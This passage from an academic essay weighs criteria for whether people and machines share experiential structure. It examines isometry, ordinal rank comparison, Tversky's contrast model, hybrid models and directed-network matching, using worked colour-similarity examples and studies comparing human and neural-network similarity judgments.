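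Distances are harder to justify than an order of similarity. If red and pink are 5 apart, the experience must contain something that would change if they were 6 apart, even if every pair stayed in the same order. People may well experience degrees of similarity as well as their order, but those degrees would also have to determine the constant added to the distances. By Kleiner and Ludwig's reasoning, a metric that is rescaled or has a different constant needs its own counterpart in experience. Distances of 6, 7 and 13 and distances of 12, 13 and 19 both fit the ratings for Jamaica, Cuba and Russia, so something in the experience would have to determine which set is right.

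People might feel that the difference between red and yellow equals the sum of the differences between red and orange and between orange and yellow, or that it is smaller. If they could judge this reliably, their judgment would limit which constants were possible. It is hard to tell by introspection whether people have such a feeling or only work out an answer when asked.

The average of two orders does worse on this test. Suppose red and pink feel 6 apart when red comes first and 4 apart when pink does. Reversing the order changes how different the colours feel, but the average remains 5, so the felt difference cannot be the aspect that corresponds to the average. It is hard to think of another aspect that does. The averaged distance may still be a useful description, which is enough for a modest structuralist like Kob but not for someone who thinks that sharing an experience consists in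 sharing its distances.

### Which versions survive

The violations are most serious for the strong version of the criterion, which holds that sharing an experiential structure consists in there being an isometry between the two sets of experiences. This version requires felt similarity to be symmetric, the constant to have a basis in experience, and a single pairing of experiences to work across contexts. The colour studies do not establish any of these.

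Isometry works better as a criterion when it is used only to rule out sameness. Hendren and colleagues hold that matching similarity relations are a necessary condition for two experiences being the same, not direct evidence that they are. Averaging is harmless here because it cannot produce a false mismatch, and a failure in one context is enough to show that two systems do not match in all contexts. The constant still matters, because two systems might fail to match only because they use the bottom of the rating scale differently. Researchers can guard against this by checking whether any constants would produce a match. For example, ratings of 2, 3 and 9 can match ratings of 6, 7 and 13, but no constants can make 2, 3 and 9 match 2, 3 and 4.

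A near-isometry can also be positive evidence that two systems largely agree about the average similarities of a simple quality, such as colour, in a particular context. This conclusion is narrower than the one defenders of isometry usually draw. Kawakita and colleagues' results support it for people's ratings and GPT-4's. To support a broader conclusion, researchers would have to choose the constant and the weights in advance, test the same pairing of colours in a new context, and check whether the asymmetries match in addition to the averages. Comparing asymmetries goes beyond isometry, because distances are symmetric and can't represent them.

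## Comparing only the order of similarities

An isometry requires researchers to say how far apart two experiences are, and most of the difficulties with repairing the distances come from that. Under an ordinal criterion, two systems match as long as they rank pairs of items by similarity in the same order. If red is closer to orange than to blue for a person, it must be for the machine too, but how much closer can differ.

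Comparing only the order of similarities also helps in practice, because people use rating scales differently. Ellenberg and Jain (2019) point out in *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding* that one person's 2 on a seven-point scale might be another person's 4. Those two people can still agree that red and purple are more alike than green and black.

### A four-colour example

Here are invented dissimilarities for a person and three machines.

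| Pair | Person | Machine A | Machine B | Machine C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red–orange | 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Orange–yellow | 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Red–yellow | 5 | 25 | 6 | 2 |
| Orange–blue | 6 | 36 | 5 | 8 |
| Red–blue | 7 | 49 | 7 | 7 |
| Yellow–blue | 8 | 64 | 8 | 6 |
| Rank correlation with the person | | 1 | 0.94 | 0.54 |

To calculate the rank correlation, rank each system's pairs from 1 (most alike) to 6 (least alike) and find the difference d between the person's rank and the machine's rank for each pair. With n pairs, the correlation is

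ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite orders. Machine A's numbers are the squares of the person's, so the order is the same and the correlation is 1, although no change of unit would make the two isometric. Machine B's numbers are much closer to the person's, but it swaps the third and fourth pairs. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/210, or about 0.94.

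Machine C, like the person, treats blue as the odd one out. But it reverses the person's ordering of the three pairs without blue, and also of the three pairs with blue. Its rank correlation with the person's ordering is still 0.54, so a moderate rank correlation may reflect agreement only about broad categories.

Six pairs of colours allow 15 comparisons. In 12 of them the two pairs share a colour, as in "is blue more like red or more like orange?" In the other three they don't. Machine B differs from the person only on one of those three, red–yellow against orange–blue, so an experiment that only asked questions with a shared colour would show a perfect match. Ellenberg and Jain consider questions with a shared item more natural. "Is red more like purple or green?" is easier to answer than "is red more like green than a cow is like a fish?"

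If two systems each rank similarities in exactly the same order as a third, they must also match each other, which is not true of near-isometries. But real data will rarely match exactly, and if a match only requires a rank correlation above some limit, two systems can each match a third without matching each other.

Some reversals are also worse than others. *Dimension-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Contrastive Embeddings for Triplets, Terminals & Top-k Nearest Neighbors* (2023) describes a measure called relaxation, the largest ratio between two distances whose order is reversed. It is 1.2 for machine B, which reverses the person's 5 and 6, and 2.5 for machine C, which reverses 2 and 5. But ratios depend on where the scale's zero is set. Adding 10 to all the person's ratings would lower C's relaxation to 1.25, so the measure depends on an arbitrary constant, which comparing only the order was meant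 to avoid.

### Removing the triangle inequality

Machine A's dissimilarities violate the triangle inequality, because red and yellow are 25 apart but the route through orange is only 13. On an ordinal criterion this doesn't matter. Victor, Aguilar and Waraich (2025), in *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments*, prove that any symmetric dissimilarity can become a metric without changing the order of the pairs, provided that it is 0 between an item and itself and positive otherwise. Their formula leaves every 0 alone and replaces every other dissimilarity D with

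d = 1 + D ÷ (1 + D)

The proof is short:

1. D ÷ (1 + D) rises as D rises, so the pairs stay in the same order.
2. D ÷ (1 + D) is always between 0 and 1, so any two different items end up between 1 and 2 apart.
3. A route through a third item has two parts, each longer than 1, so it is longer than 2. The direct distance is shorter than 2, so the triangle inequality holds.

For Jamaica, Cuba and Russia, the ratings of 2, 3 and 9 become 1.67, 1.75 and 1.90, so the route through Cuba is now 3.42, longer than the direct distance of 1.90. Adding a constant would also work, and an ordinal criterion doesn't require a choice between the two repairs because both preserve the order. Diminishing returns in colour perception also cause less trouble under this criterion, because two systems can disagree about how far apart red and yellow are and still agree that they are the most different pair among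 red, orange and yellow.

But the formula works on any symmetric table, including one filled with random numbers. So if only the order is meaningful, saying that the similarities form a metric space means only that they are symmetric. The claim is more informative if it specifies a particular kind of space. Meulman, in a note on Shepard's early work on scaling, explains that N − 1 dimensions are enough to reproduce any order among N items exactly, but that fewer may not be. A 92-dimensional space can therefore always fit the order of people's judgments of 93 colours, but a three-dimensional space may not.

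### Asymmetry is a fact about order

The repair works only on symmetric dissimilarities. Like adding a constant, it preserves order, so it cannot remove an asymmetry, where one direction seems more different than the other. For the same reason, it cannot remove a context reversal, such as the change in Austria's nearest neighbour from Sweden to Hungary.

An ordinal comparison can at least include these facts. Instead of averaging the two directions, researchers can rank them separately, which gives 12 entries instead of six for four colours. Two systems with opposite asymmetries would no longer match. To include context, researchers need a separate ranking for each set of items, with the same pairing of items throughout.

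Victor and colleagues also offer a way to test for symmetry without ratings. On each trial, a participant sees a reference item and says which of two others is more like it. Suppose people usually make these choices:

- With red as the reference, they choose orange over yellow.
- With orange as the reference, they choose yellow over red.
- With yellow as the reference, they choose red over orange.

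If direction made no difference, the first choice would mean that the red–orange dissimilarity is smaller than the red–yellow one, the third that red–yellow is smaller than orange–yellow, and the second that orange–yellow is smaller than red–orange. Red–orange would then be smaller than itself. Victor and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, symmetry rules out only this kind of cycle among three items, in either direction.

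Because people's choices vary, the researchers estimate the probability that the underlying preferences do not form a circle. Their symmetry index is the average logarithm of this probability over all groups of three. It is 0 if the choices are certainly compatible with symmetry. Without any data it is about −0.29, the logarithm of ¾, because two of the eight possible patterns are circles.

They applied this index and two others to three experiments.

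| Stimuli | Participants | Symmetry | Strict hierarchy | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 black-and-white textures | 4 | Compatible | Incompatible | Depends on the subset |
| 24 photographs of faces | 2 | Compatible | Compatible within each age group | About the same as with no data |
| 16 grey disks with a black or white surround | 3 | Compatible | Incompatible | Compatible, especially with one surround |

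For textures and faces, participants ranked eight items by similarity to a reference, which gave 28,000 judgments per person. The symmetry index was usually above −0.1, which corresponds to a probability of about 90 per cent or more for a typical group of three.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the test cannot detect the kind of asymmetry Tversky described. Suppose a choice depends on the distance from the reference to each option plus a bias for that option. Adding the reference's own bias to both totals would not change which is smaller, and would make the totals symmetric:

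d(r,x) + b(r) + b(x)

Here r is the reference, x is an option, and b is the bias. Nosofsky's item biases would therefore always pass the test, however large they were. The contrast model would also pass if the saliences of features are additive. The results are evidence only against asymmetries that no set of biases could produce.

The brightness experiment can't provide even that evidence. Participants picked the odd one out of three disks, so no disk served as the reference. The researchers counted each pick as two judgments. Picking disk 1 counted as judging that disk 2 was closer to disk 3 than to disk 1, and that disk 3 was closer to disk 2 than to disk 1. To produce a circle, people would have to pick disk 1 more often than disk 3, disk 3 more often than disk 2, and disk 2 more often than disk 1, which is impossible.

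### Hierarchies and trees

The other two indices assume symmetry and test for particular kinds of space. In a strict hierarchy, or ultrametric space, the distance between two items depends only on the smallest group that contains both. For example, two photographs of the same woman would be equally far from any given photograph of someone else. The face experiment used two photographs of each of 12 people, split equally by sex and among three age groups. Judgments fit a hierarchy within each age group but not across the whole set.

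The tree index tests for a looser structure, in which the distance between two items is the length of the path along a tree's branches. Red, yellow, green and blue, arranged around a circle, can't fit a tree. Green is the furthest from red, and among yellow, green and blue, yellow and blue are the furthest apart. In a tree, the longest distances cannot cross like this. A straight line is a simple tree, so the index can also rule out that the items vary along a single dimension.

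A grey disk looks darker on a white surround than on a black one, but researchers disagree about whether the surround only shifts the disk along one scale of brightness. The brightness experiment tested this using only the order of similarities. With a single surround, all three participants' judgments fitted a line. With both surrounds, one participant's index stayed between −0.08 and −0.03, while another's fell to between −0.26 and −0.17 (with no data, the index would be −0.41). This suggested that the surround affected the structure more for some people than for others.

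### Is order too weak to fix a structure?

With few items, an ordinal match is easy to get. If researchers don't know which items correspond, any two systems with three items and no ties will match, because researchers can always line up the closest pair in one system with the closest pair in the other, and do the same for the next closest and the furthest. Four items have six pairs, which can come in 720 orders, and there are 24 ways to assign one system's items to the other's, so a random order would match about one time in 30.

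More items tell researchers much more. Shepard, in *The Analysis of Proximities*, described a computer program that reconstructs the positions of points from the order of their distances. Researchers had conjectured since the 1960s that order is enough to recover a large set of points approximately, and Kleindessner and von Luxburg (2014), in *Uniqueness of Ordinal Embedding*, proved it. Arias-Castro (2015), in *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding*, sets out what the proof assumes:

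- The items are points in a Euclidean space with a known number of dimensions.
- They lie in a bounded, connected, open region that meets some further conditions, such as a union of finitely many balls.
- As the number of items grows, they fill the region ever more densely.
- The correct order of all the distances is known.

Any arrangement in the same number of dimensions that preserves the order must then come ever closer to the original, apart from a change of scale, a shift, a rotation or a reflection. Arias-Castro also proves that comparisons with a shared item are enough, so researchers don't need to compare separate pairs, such as red and green with cows and fish.

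Ellenberg and Jain's proof for points on a line shows why density matters. It places the two outermost items at 0 and 1. Any item closer to the right end than to the left must lie beyond the midpoint, so the first such item marks the middle, with an error no larger than the local gap between items. Repeating this for each half marks the quarters, then the eighths, and so on. If there are no large gaps, these marks determine every item's position to within a small error.

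The order fixes the shape only together with the assumption about the space, so this result doesn't contradict Victor and colleagues' repair, which keeps the order but squeezes all the distances into the range from 1 to 2. The squeezed distances can't all fit into a space with few dimensions. Three dimensions, for example, have no room for 93 colours that are all more than 1 and less than 2 apart.

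Assumptions other than Euclidean space would also work. Tingley (1985) reports that Beals, Krantz and Tversky found the conditions under which order determines a convex metric, up to a change of scale. In a convex metric space, any two points have a third point between them, whose distances to the two add up to the distance between them. Tversky and Gati's results cast doubt on a similar additivity for objects with separable dimensions. Order is therefore more likely to determine a structure for single patches of colour than for faces or scenes.

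The region also has to be connected. In Ellenberg and Jain's counterexample, the points lie on a line, half of them near 0 and half near 1. Moving the second group 1,000 units further away adds 1,000 to every distance between the groups and doesn't change the distances within them, so the order of the distances stays the same. They compare this to a list of colours and animals. People will reliably say that red is more like blue than like a bird, but we shouldn't expect their answers to show whether the bird is ten times as far from red as blue is.

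Colours and sounds may be related in the same way. If so, the order of similarities could fix the structure of each sense but not the distance between the two senses. A structuralist could accept this and say that experience contains no such distance. Kleiner and Ludwig's condition supports that reply, since the order of similarities meets it more easily than exact distances do.

People also make mistakes, and the theorem assumes a complete and correct order. For 93 colours, a complete order would mean about 9.1 million comparisons of one pair of colours with another. *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding* studies the more realistic case in which each comparison has some chance of being reversed.

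### Counting nearest neighbours

The order of similarities can also rule out a low-dimensional space directly. Suppose people find each of 20 fruits more like the general concept "fruit" than like any of the other fruits. A flat page that preserved this order would place apple and banana each closer to "fruit" than to each other. The line between them would then be the longest side of the triangle they form with "fruit", so the angle at "fruit" would be more than 60 degrees. The same would be true of every pair of fruits, and only five such angles fit around a point, so the page could hold at most five of the 20 fruits.

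*Maximizing the Maximum Degree* (2024) gives the general limit. However many points there are, the number that share a nearest neighbour cannot exceed the space's kissing number, the most equal-sized balls that can touch another of the same size without overlapping. This number is 6 in two dimensions (the sixth requires ties) and 12 in three. The 20 fruits therefore need at least four dimensions, and no rescaling that preserves order can reduce that.

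Real data are rarely so extreme, so a statistical measure is more useful. In *Nearest neighbor analysis of point processes*, Tversky, Rinott and Newman count how many items have each item as their nearest neighbour, then average the squares of these counts to measure "centrality". If "fruit" is the nearest neighbour of all 20 fruits, and apple is the nearest neighbour of "fruit", the average is (20² + 1²) ÷ 21, or about 19. If each item were the nearest neighbour of exactly one other, the average would be 1. For points on a flat page, it can't be more than 5 unless some distances are tied.

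Tversky and Hutchinson used this kind of analysis in 1986 to compare models of similarity data. According to Victor and colleagues, Tversky and Hutchinson found that trees suited furniture and musical instruments better than low-dimensional spaces did, but were not better for lights, shapes and tones. This result is more favorable to quality spaces than most of Tversky's findings, because structuralists usually propose such spaces for simple qualities like lights and tones.

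The same limits hardly constrain a machine's internal states, which often have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. With that many dimensions, even randomly placed points can include a few hubs, which are the nearest neighbours of many other points. Before treating hubs in a model's internal states as a human-like structure, researchers should check whether the same items are hubs in the human data.

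### Ordinal tests of people and machines

Some recent comparisons between people and machines already use only the order of similarities. Linhardt and colleagues, for example, asked only which of two words is closer in meaning to a third, so they didn't have to assume anything about how people and models use a rating scale.

This kind of question also hides asymmetries, for the same reason the symmetry index does. If people's choices depend on distances plus a bias for each word, a set of symmetric internal similarities could reproduce all of those choices. So close agreement with people's choices can't show whether the model has the same asymmetries as people, or any at all.

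To test whether a model shares the asymmetries in people's similarity judgments, researchers would need people and the model to rate each pair in both directions, then compute a rank correlation over all the ordered pairs. Because the asymmetries are usually small, a high correlation could come almost entirely from the large differences between pairs. Researchers would also need to check whether the model and people agree about which direction of each pair is more similar, and how often two groups of people agree about it.

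## Comparing features instead of distances

Two systems can rank similarities in the same order for different reasons. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) note in *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* that if a dog is more similar to a cow than to a car, the reason could be that the dog and cow are both animals, are both natural, or have similar shapes. Tversky's contrast model scores similarity by shared and distinctive features, which suggests comparing those reasons directly.

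### What it means to share a feature structure

Suppose a person thinks of three things in terms of three features.

| | Flies | Alive | Has feathers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | yes | yes | yes |
| Bat | yes | yes | no |
| Plane | yes | no | no |

A machine has three units that can each be on or off. The first is on for all three items, the second for the robin and the bat, and the third for the robin alone. Pairing the units with the features in that order preserves which item has which feature, so the machine shares the person's feature structure. If the third unit were on for the plane instead of the robin, no pairing would work.

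A stricter criterion would also require the features to have the same weights. For example, if flying matters twice as much as feathers to the person, it would have to matter twice as much to the machine. The strictest version would also require the contrast model's other weights to match.

A feature match can include asymmetries, unlike an isometry. Researchers who know what the features are can therefore match them without averaging the judgments from the two orders of comparison or adding a constant to make the triangle inequality hold.

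### What the representation theorem delivers

Tversky derived the contrast model from five assumptions about the order of similarities:

- **Matching:** The similarity of a to b depends only on the features they share, those only a has and those only b has.
- **Monotonicity:** Similarity rises when two items gain a shared feature or lose a distinctive one. If the features of block letters are their strokes, E is more similar to F than to I.
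- **Independence:** The combined effect of any two of these sets of features does not depend on the third. Suppose two round faces, one of them smiling, are more alike than two sharp faces, one of them frowning. That must stay true whether the other face in each pair has a straight eyebrow or a curved one.
- **Solvability:** The items are varied enough to provide the combinations of features and levels of similarity that the proof needs.
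- **Invariance:** If two differences in salience are equal when the features are shared, they are also equal when the features are distinctive.

If all five hold, then by Tversky's representation theorem there is a scale f for the salience of features and a scale S for similarity. S has the form of the contrast model and ranks every pair in the observed order. Both are interval scales, like Celsius, so differences between values on each scale are meaningful, even though the judgments provide only an order. Tversky compared the theorem to von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which derives numerical utilities from a person's preferences between gambles.

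The solvability assumption requires every level of similarity between two observed levels to occur somewhere among the items, which is impossible for a finite set such as 93 colours. Experimenters can test some of the other assumptions, but they have to treat this one as an idealisation.

The theorem shows how to weigh a given set of features but not how to find them, which is a bigger limitation for comparing minds. Tversky acknowledged that any test of the axioms also tests the experimenter's choice of features, and that independence could hold for one choice and fail for another. He thought that even the features of block letters should include global properties such as symmetry, as well as strokes.

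### Distance as a special case

If shared features count for nothing and both items' distinctive features count equally, the contrast model reduces to a distance:

d(a,b) = f(A−B) + f(B−A)

The distance between two items is the total weight of the features that exactly one of them has. If each feature has a fixed positive weight, this distance satisfies the triangle inequality. When a and c differ on a feature, any third item b must differ from one of them on it, because b either has the feature or lacks it. Every feature that adds to the direct distance from a to c therefore adds the same weight to the distance through b.

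A feature theorist can therefore accept that some similarities are metric. More than one model can also describe the same distances. *Network Representations of City-Block Models* gives a rule for turning city-block coordinates into a network with the same distances, and the rule also works for models based on shared features, distinctive features or trees.

### Asking people for the features

The simplest way to find the features is to ask people to list them. In one of Tversky's studies, 48 people rated the similarity of every pair of 12 vehicles, including a bus, a raft and a sled. Another 40 people had 70 seconds per vehicle to list its features. They listed 324 features, 100 of which belonged to more than one vehicle.

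Tversky then used the lists to predict the ratings, first by counting features and then by giving more weight to those that more people had mentioned.

| Measure of the features | Correlation with shared features | Correlation with distinctive features | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features | .68 | −.36 | .72 |
| Weighted by frequency of mention | .84 | −.64 | .87 |

A correlation of .87 means that the feature lists accounted for about three-quarters of the variance in the similarity ratings, even though different people made the lists and the ratings. When Tversky instead estimated the features' weights from the similarity ratings, the correlation rose to .94. That figure is less impressive, because he used the same ratings to set the weights and to test them.

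The study shows that features can predict similarity without being inferred from it, at least for things people can describe. Tversky noted, though, that people may mention a feature often because it is easy to name rather than because it affects similarity much. The method is even harder to apply to colours, since people can list little about a patch of orange except that it looks somewhat red and somewhat yellow.

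### Different features, same similarities

If people can't list the features, researchers have to infer them from the similarities. But different sets of features can produce the same similarities. Here are two ways to describe four items, W to Z, using numbered features that each have a weight of 1.

| Item | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 5, 6, 7 |
| X | 2 | 5 |
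| Y | 3 | 6 |
| Z | 4 | 7 |

If only distinctive features count, every pair is 2 apart under both descriptions. But no two items share a feature in the first description, while W shares one with each of the other items in the second. Two systems could therefore agree perfectly about these similarities and still have feature structures that do not match.

Asymmetries in people's ratings could help distinguish the two descriptions. If people give more weight to the subject's distinctive features than to the referent's, the second description predicts that they will rate X as more similar to W than W is to X, while the first predicts no difference. But these asymmetries may be too small and unreliable to help much.

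The weights can be ambiguous even when the features are known. Tversky reports Sattath's theorem that any symmetric contrast model with additive weights is equivalent to one that uses only distinctive features.

| | Shared features count | Only distinctive features count |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of "animal" | 2 | 3 |
| Weights of the dog's and cat's own features | 1 each | 1 each |
| Weight of the car's own feature | 1 | 2 |
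| Similarity of dog and cat | 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 | 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Similarity of dog and car | 0 − 3 − 1 = −4 | 2 − 4 − 2 = −4 |

The 2 at the start of each sum in the last column is a constant. The cat and the car also score −4 in both models, so we can't tell from the similarities whether someone notices what a dog and a cat have in common or only how each differs from a car. *Common and distinctive features in stimulus representation* examines how the features researchers recover from real data, such as similarities between kinship terms, depend on the rule they assume.

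Experimenters can often separate the two rules by changing the items. Ritov, Gati and Tversky (1990), in *Differential Weighting of Common and Distinctive Components*, describe a method that uses drawings of faces. Adding glasses to both faces should make them more similar if shared features count, but should make no difference if only distinctive features do. Adding glasses to one face should make them less similar. The weight of shared features is the rise in similarity divided by the sum of the rise and the fall, so a value above .5 means that a feature matters more when it is shared.

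In their first experiment, this weight was .94 for written descriptions of people and .26 for pictures of landscapes and houses. The weight also depended on how the experimenters arranged the pictures. In another experiment, it was .73 when a horizontal line joined the objects into a scene and .82 when vertical lines separated them. Jumbling the parts of a scene raised it from .51 to .58. A person and a machine could therefore fail a test of equal weights just because they saw different layouts, so researchers would have to give both the same task.

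The method is also hard to apply to simple experiences. An experimenter can add glasses to a face, but there is no obvious part to add to a shade of red.

### Do features presuppose similarity?

*On the similarity of features* (1988) raises the more basic objection that people identify features by judging what is similar, so features can't explain similarity unless something else picks them out. A bus and a bicycle share the feature "has wheels" only if a bus wheel and a bicycle wheel are alike enough to count as the same kind of thing.

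Nelson Goodman had made a related argument in "Seven Strictures on Similarity". If belonging to any group of things counts as a property, any two things share the same number of properties. Four items, for example, can form 16 groups, including the empty one, and any two items belong together in exactly four. Someone has to decide which groups matter, and the natural choice is groups of things that seem alike.

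This circularity isn't always a problem. Judging that two wheels are alike may be easier than judging how similar a bus is to a bicycle, so the features still explain something. Other features, such as being a multiple of three, can be defined without mentioning similarity. But simple qualities may have no simpler features to compare. Saying that orange and red share the feature "reddish" seems to be another way of saying that they look alike.

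If researchers infer the features of colour experience from similarity judgments, comparing features adds no new evidence about the experience. If the features are qualities that experiences have independently of their similarities, then an experience's similarities to others don't make it the experience it is, contrary to the strong version of structuralism. A structuralist could reply that only the pattern of features matters, not what each feature is like. But then a pattern of smells could perfectly match a pattern of sounds, and the structuralist would need some other reason to count them as different experiences.

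Comparison may also change which features count. Markman and Gentner (1993), in *Splitting the Differences*, propose that people line up the structures of two things before seeing what matches. Some differences depend on this alignment, such as a car having four wheels where a motorcycle has two, while others, such as a car having a roof, have no counterpart. A fixed table of features leaves out this distinction. Hahn et al. (2003) argue that feature sets and points in space are both too simple to represent natural objects, since most theories of how people represent them involve more structure.

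### Continuous qualities and hybrid models

Tversky thought features could represent continuous qualities too. A louder tone could have all the features of a quieter one and some more. Tones of different pitch could have overlapping sets of features, with neighbouring pitches sharing the most.

The same idea works for hue. With 12 evenly spaced hues and 12 features, each belonging to six hues in a row, every hue has six features. Neighbouring hues share five of them, hues two steps apart share four, and opposite hues share none. Counting distinctive features gives the distance around the circle, but it uses 12 features where a single angle would do. Distinguishing more hues takes more features, and each feature only indicates that a hue lies in a certain part of the circle. People probably do not experience hue as a list of such facts.

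Navarro and Lee, in *Combining Dimensions and Features in Similarity-Based Representations*, avoid this by using both kinds of description. Their model adds up the weights of the features two items share, then subtracts the distance between the items in a space. They tested it on people's judgments of how similar the numbers 0 to 9 are as abstract concepts.

| Model | Variance explained |
|---|---|
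| Two dimensions | 78.6% |
| Eight features | 90.9% |
| One dimension and four features | 90.0% |

The hybrid explains almost as much as the eight features, and it is easier to interpret. Its dimension orders the numbers almost correctly by size, and its features are the powers of two, the multiples of three, the even numbers and the powers of three. One dimension did better than two or three on Navarro and Lee's statistical test, but four features did not do clearly better than other numbers of features. The test also relied on an assumption about how noisy the judgments were.

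The features again depend on the model. The eight-feature model includes the odd numbers, while the hybrid includes the even numbers instead. Both fit well, so a good fit does not establish which of these features people use.

A model that combines a space with a list of features may suit experience better than either alone. Hue could vary along a dimension, while a face could have both continuous proportions and separate features such as glasses. But a hybrid criterion would require two systems to match in both distances and features. Researchers would have to justify both, and decide which similarities belong to which part of the model.

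### Neural networks that use Tversky's formula

Researchers can build the features into a machine. In *Tversky Neural Networks*, Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning represent each feature as a list of numbers, in the same form as the network's internal state for an item. The inner product of the feature's list and the item's list gives a score. If the score is positive, the item has the feature, and a higher score makes the feature more salient. Training adjusts the features and the weights in the contrast formula.

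The researchers used this method in place of standard layers in existing networks. When they trained only the last layer of an image network to recognise bird species, accuracy rose from 36.0 to 44.9 per cent. When they trained the whole network, it rose only from 83.6 to 83.7 per cent. A modified GPT-2, a language model from 2019, predicted text better than the standard version when they trained both from scratch, and in one set-up it did so with 34.8 per cent fewer parameters. It did slightly worse in one comparison that started from OpenAI's trained weights.

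After training, the networks gave more weight to the distinctive features of an item than to those of the prototype they compared it with. Tversky proposed that people do the same when the item is the subject and the prototype is the referent. But the networks may do this for a practical reason. The learned prototype of a handwritten 7 combines features from different ways of writing the number, including a bar through the middle. A particular 7 may lack the bar, so missing a feature of the prototype is much weaker evidence against an item's being a 7 than having a feature that no 7 has.

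The experiments measured how well the networks classified images and predicted text, not whether their similarity judgments matched people's. They show that Tversky's formula can be useful in a network, but not that the network uses the same features as people.

### Features extracted from choices

Other researchers infer features from the odd-one-out choices of people or models. A method called SPoSE gives each object a score of zero or more on each of several dimensions. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) gives the formula for the probability that k is the odd one out:

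P(k) = e^(xᵢ·xⱼ) ÷ (e^(xᵢ·xⱼ) + e^(xᵢ·xₖ) + e^(xⱼ·xₖ))

Here xᵢ·xⱼ, the inner product of the scores of objects i and j, is their similarity. If a dog and a cat have a similarity of 2, and each has a similarity of 0.5 with a car, the car is the odd one out about 69 per cent of the time.

If the scores could only be 0 or 1, xᵢ·xⱼ would be the number of features the two objects share. The method is therefore a graded version of the contrast model in which distinctive features have no weight. It is also symmetric, so it cannot represent the asymmetries that were one of Tversky's main reasons for using features.

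Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, used a related method on 4.7 million human choices about 1,854 objects and on 20 million choices calculated from the internal states of VGG-16, an image-recognition network. They found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. The human dimensions mostly concerned what things are or what people know about them, such as being food. The network relied more on visual properties, such as being round or green, and on mixtures of the two kinds. Where dimensions seemed to match, closer comparison showed that the network's versions only approximated the human ones.

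In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million choices from language models, including some that also process images. The choices covered the same number of objects as the earlier study and produced 66 dimensions, many of them interpretable. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' representations share fundamental similarities with people's but are not identical. The similar numbers of dimensions in the two studies are weak evidence of a shared structure, because these methods favour solutions in which each object has only a few properties.

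The dimensions also may not be unique. Mahner, Lam and colleagues extract theirs from a table of similarities instead of individual choices, and they note that different random starting points can produce solutions that fit about equally well. They ran the method 30 times on each data set and kept the most typical result. The dimensions were fairly stable, with an average reliability above .82 for every data set. But the method requires a symmetric table, so for word associations the researchers added the responses in both directions, which removes asymmetries like the one between "keg" and "beer".

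*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) treats one published set of human dimensions as the ground truth for judging language models. That is reasonable for ranking models, but the human dimensions are estimates from a symmetric model. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* uses dimensions from human choices to make models more human-like. If such a model later matches people on those dimensions, the match mainly shows that the training worked.

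Neither Tversky networks nor extracted dimensions provide a criterion for shared experience. Researchers calculate the dimensions from choices, so two systems that made the same choices would get the same dimensions, apart from differences between runs, however else the systems differed. Comparing dimensions is more useful when the choices partly disagree, because it can show which properties are responsible for the disagreement, as it did with VGG-16.

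Which properties match also matters more for experience than how many match. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared people and language models on about 4,442 words. The models recovered features unrelated to sensing and moving, but not those related to them. A model could therefore match people on most features of a concept such as "lemon" and still differ on how a lemon looks, smells and tastes.

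## Structures that keep direction: networks, enriched categories and quantum models

The contrast model can keep the direction of a comparison, but researchers have to know the features first. Directed networks, enriched categories and quantum models keep direction without a list of features.

| Proposal | In place of distance | Metric axioms it keeps | What counts as a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed network | Any number for each ordered pair | None | The same numbers under some pairing of items |
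| Enriched category of distances | A distance that can differ by direction | Minimality and the triangle inequality | The same directed distances under some pairing |
| Quantum model | What remains of a thought after two projections | None in general | No established criterion |

### Matching directed networks

Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport searches for the best matching between two tables of distances without using the items' labels. Chowdhury and Mémoli (2018), in *The Gromov-Wasserstein distance between networks and stable network invariants*, extend it to tables that break the metric axioms. Each of their networks has a set of items, a number ω(x,x′) for each ordered pair, and a weight for each item, with the weights adding up to 1. Since ω(x,x′) can differ from ω(x′,x) and ω(x,x) need not be 0, a network can record both asymmetry and unequal self-similarity.

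A matching μ divides the total weight among pairs of items, one from each system. The distance between networks X and Y is

d(X,Y) = ½ × min over μ of [Σ |ω_X(x,x′) − ω_Y(y,y′)|^p × μ(x,y) × μ(x′,y′)]^(1/p)

For every two matched pairs, (x, y) and (x′, y′), the formula compares the number from x to x′ in one system with the number from y to y′ in the other. It sums the weighted differences and uses the matching with the smallest total. A larger p gives large differences more influence.

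Averaging made systems A (6 from red to pink, 4 from pink to red) and B (5 in both directions) identical, but the network distance separates them. With equal weights and p = 1, the calculation is:

1. Match red with red and pink with pink, which puts a weight of ½ on each match.
2. Comparing each colour with itself adds nothing, because both systems give 0.
3. Red to pink adds |6 − 5| × ½ × ½ = ¼, and pink to red adds |4 − 5| × ½ × ½ = ¼.
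4. Half of the total is ¼, and no other matching gives less.

System C has A's asymmetry in reverse. The distance between A and C is 0, because matching A's red with C's pink and A's pink with C's red fits perfectly. A third colour can rule out this swap. Suppose both systems put yellow 9 from red and 7 from pink, in both directions. Matching red with red gets the asymmetry wrong, and matching red with pink gets the distances to yellow wrong, so no matching is perfect. Averaging the two directions would still make A and C identical.

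Chowdhury and Mémoli prove that the distance is 0 only if the networks are the same apart from splitting or merging items that are identical in every comparison. A machine with two pinks that it never distinguishes could therefore match a person with one, if the two pinks together had the same weight as the person's one. The researcher chooses the weights. Equal weights seem natural for colours, but they would give reds more influence in a set with many reds and few blues.

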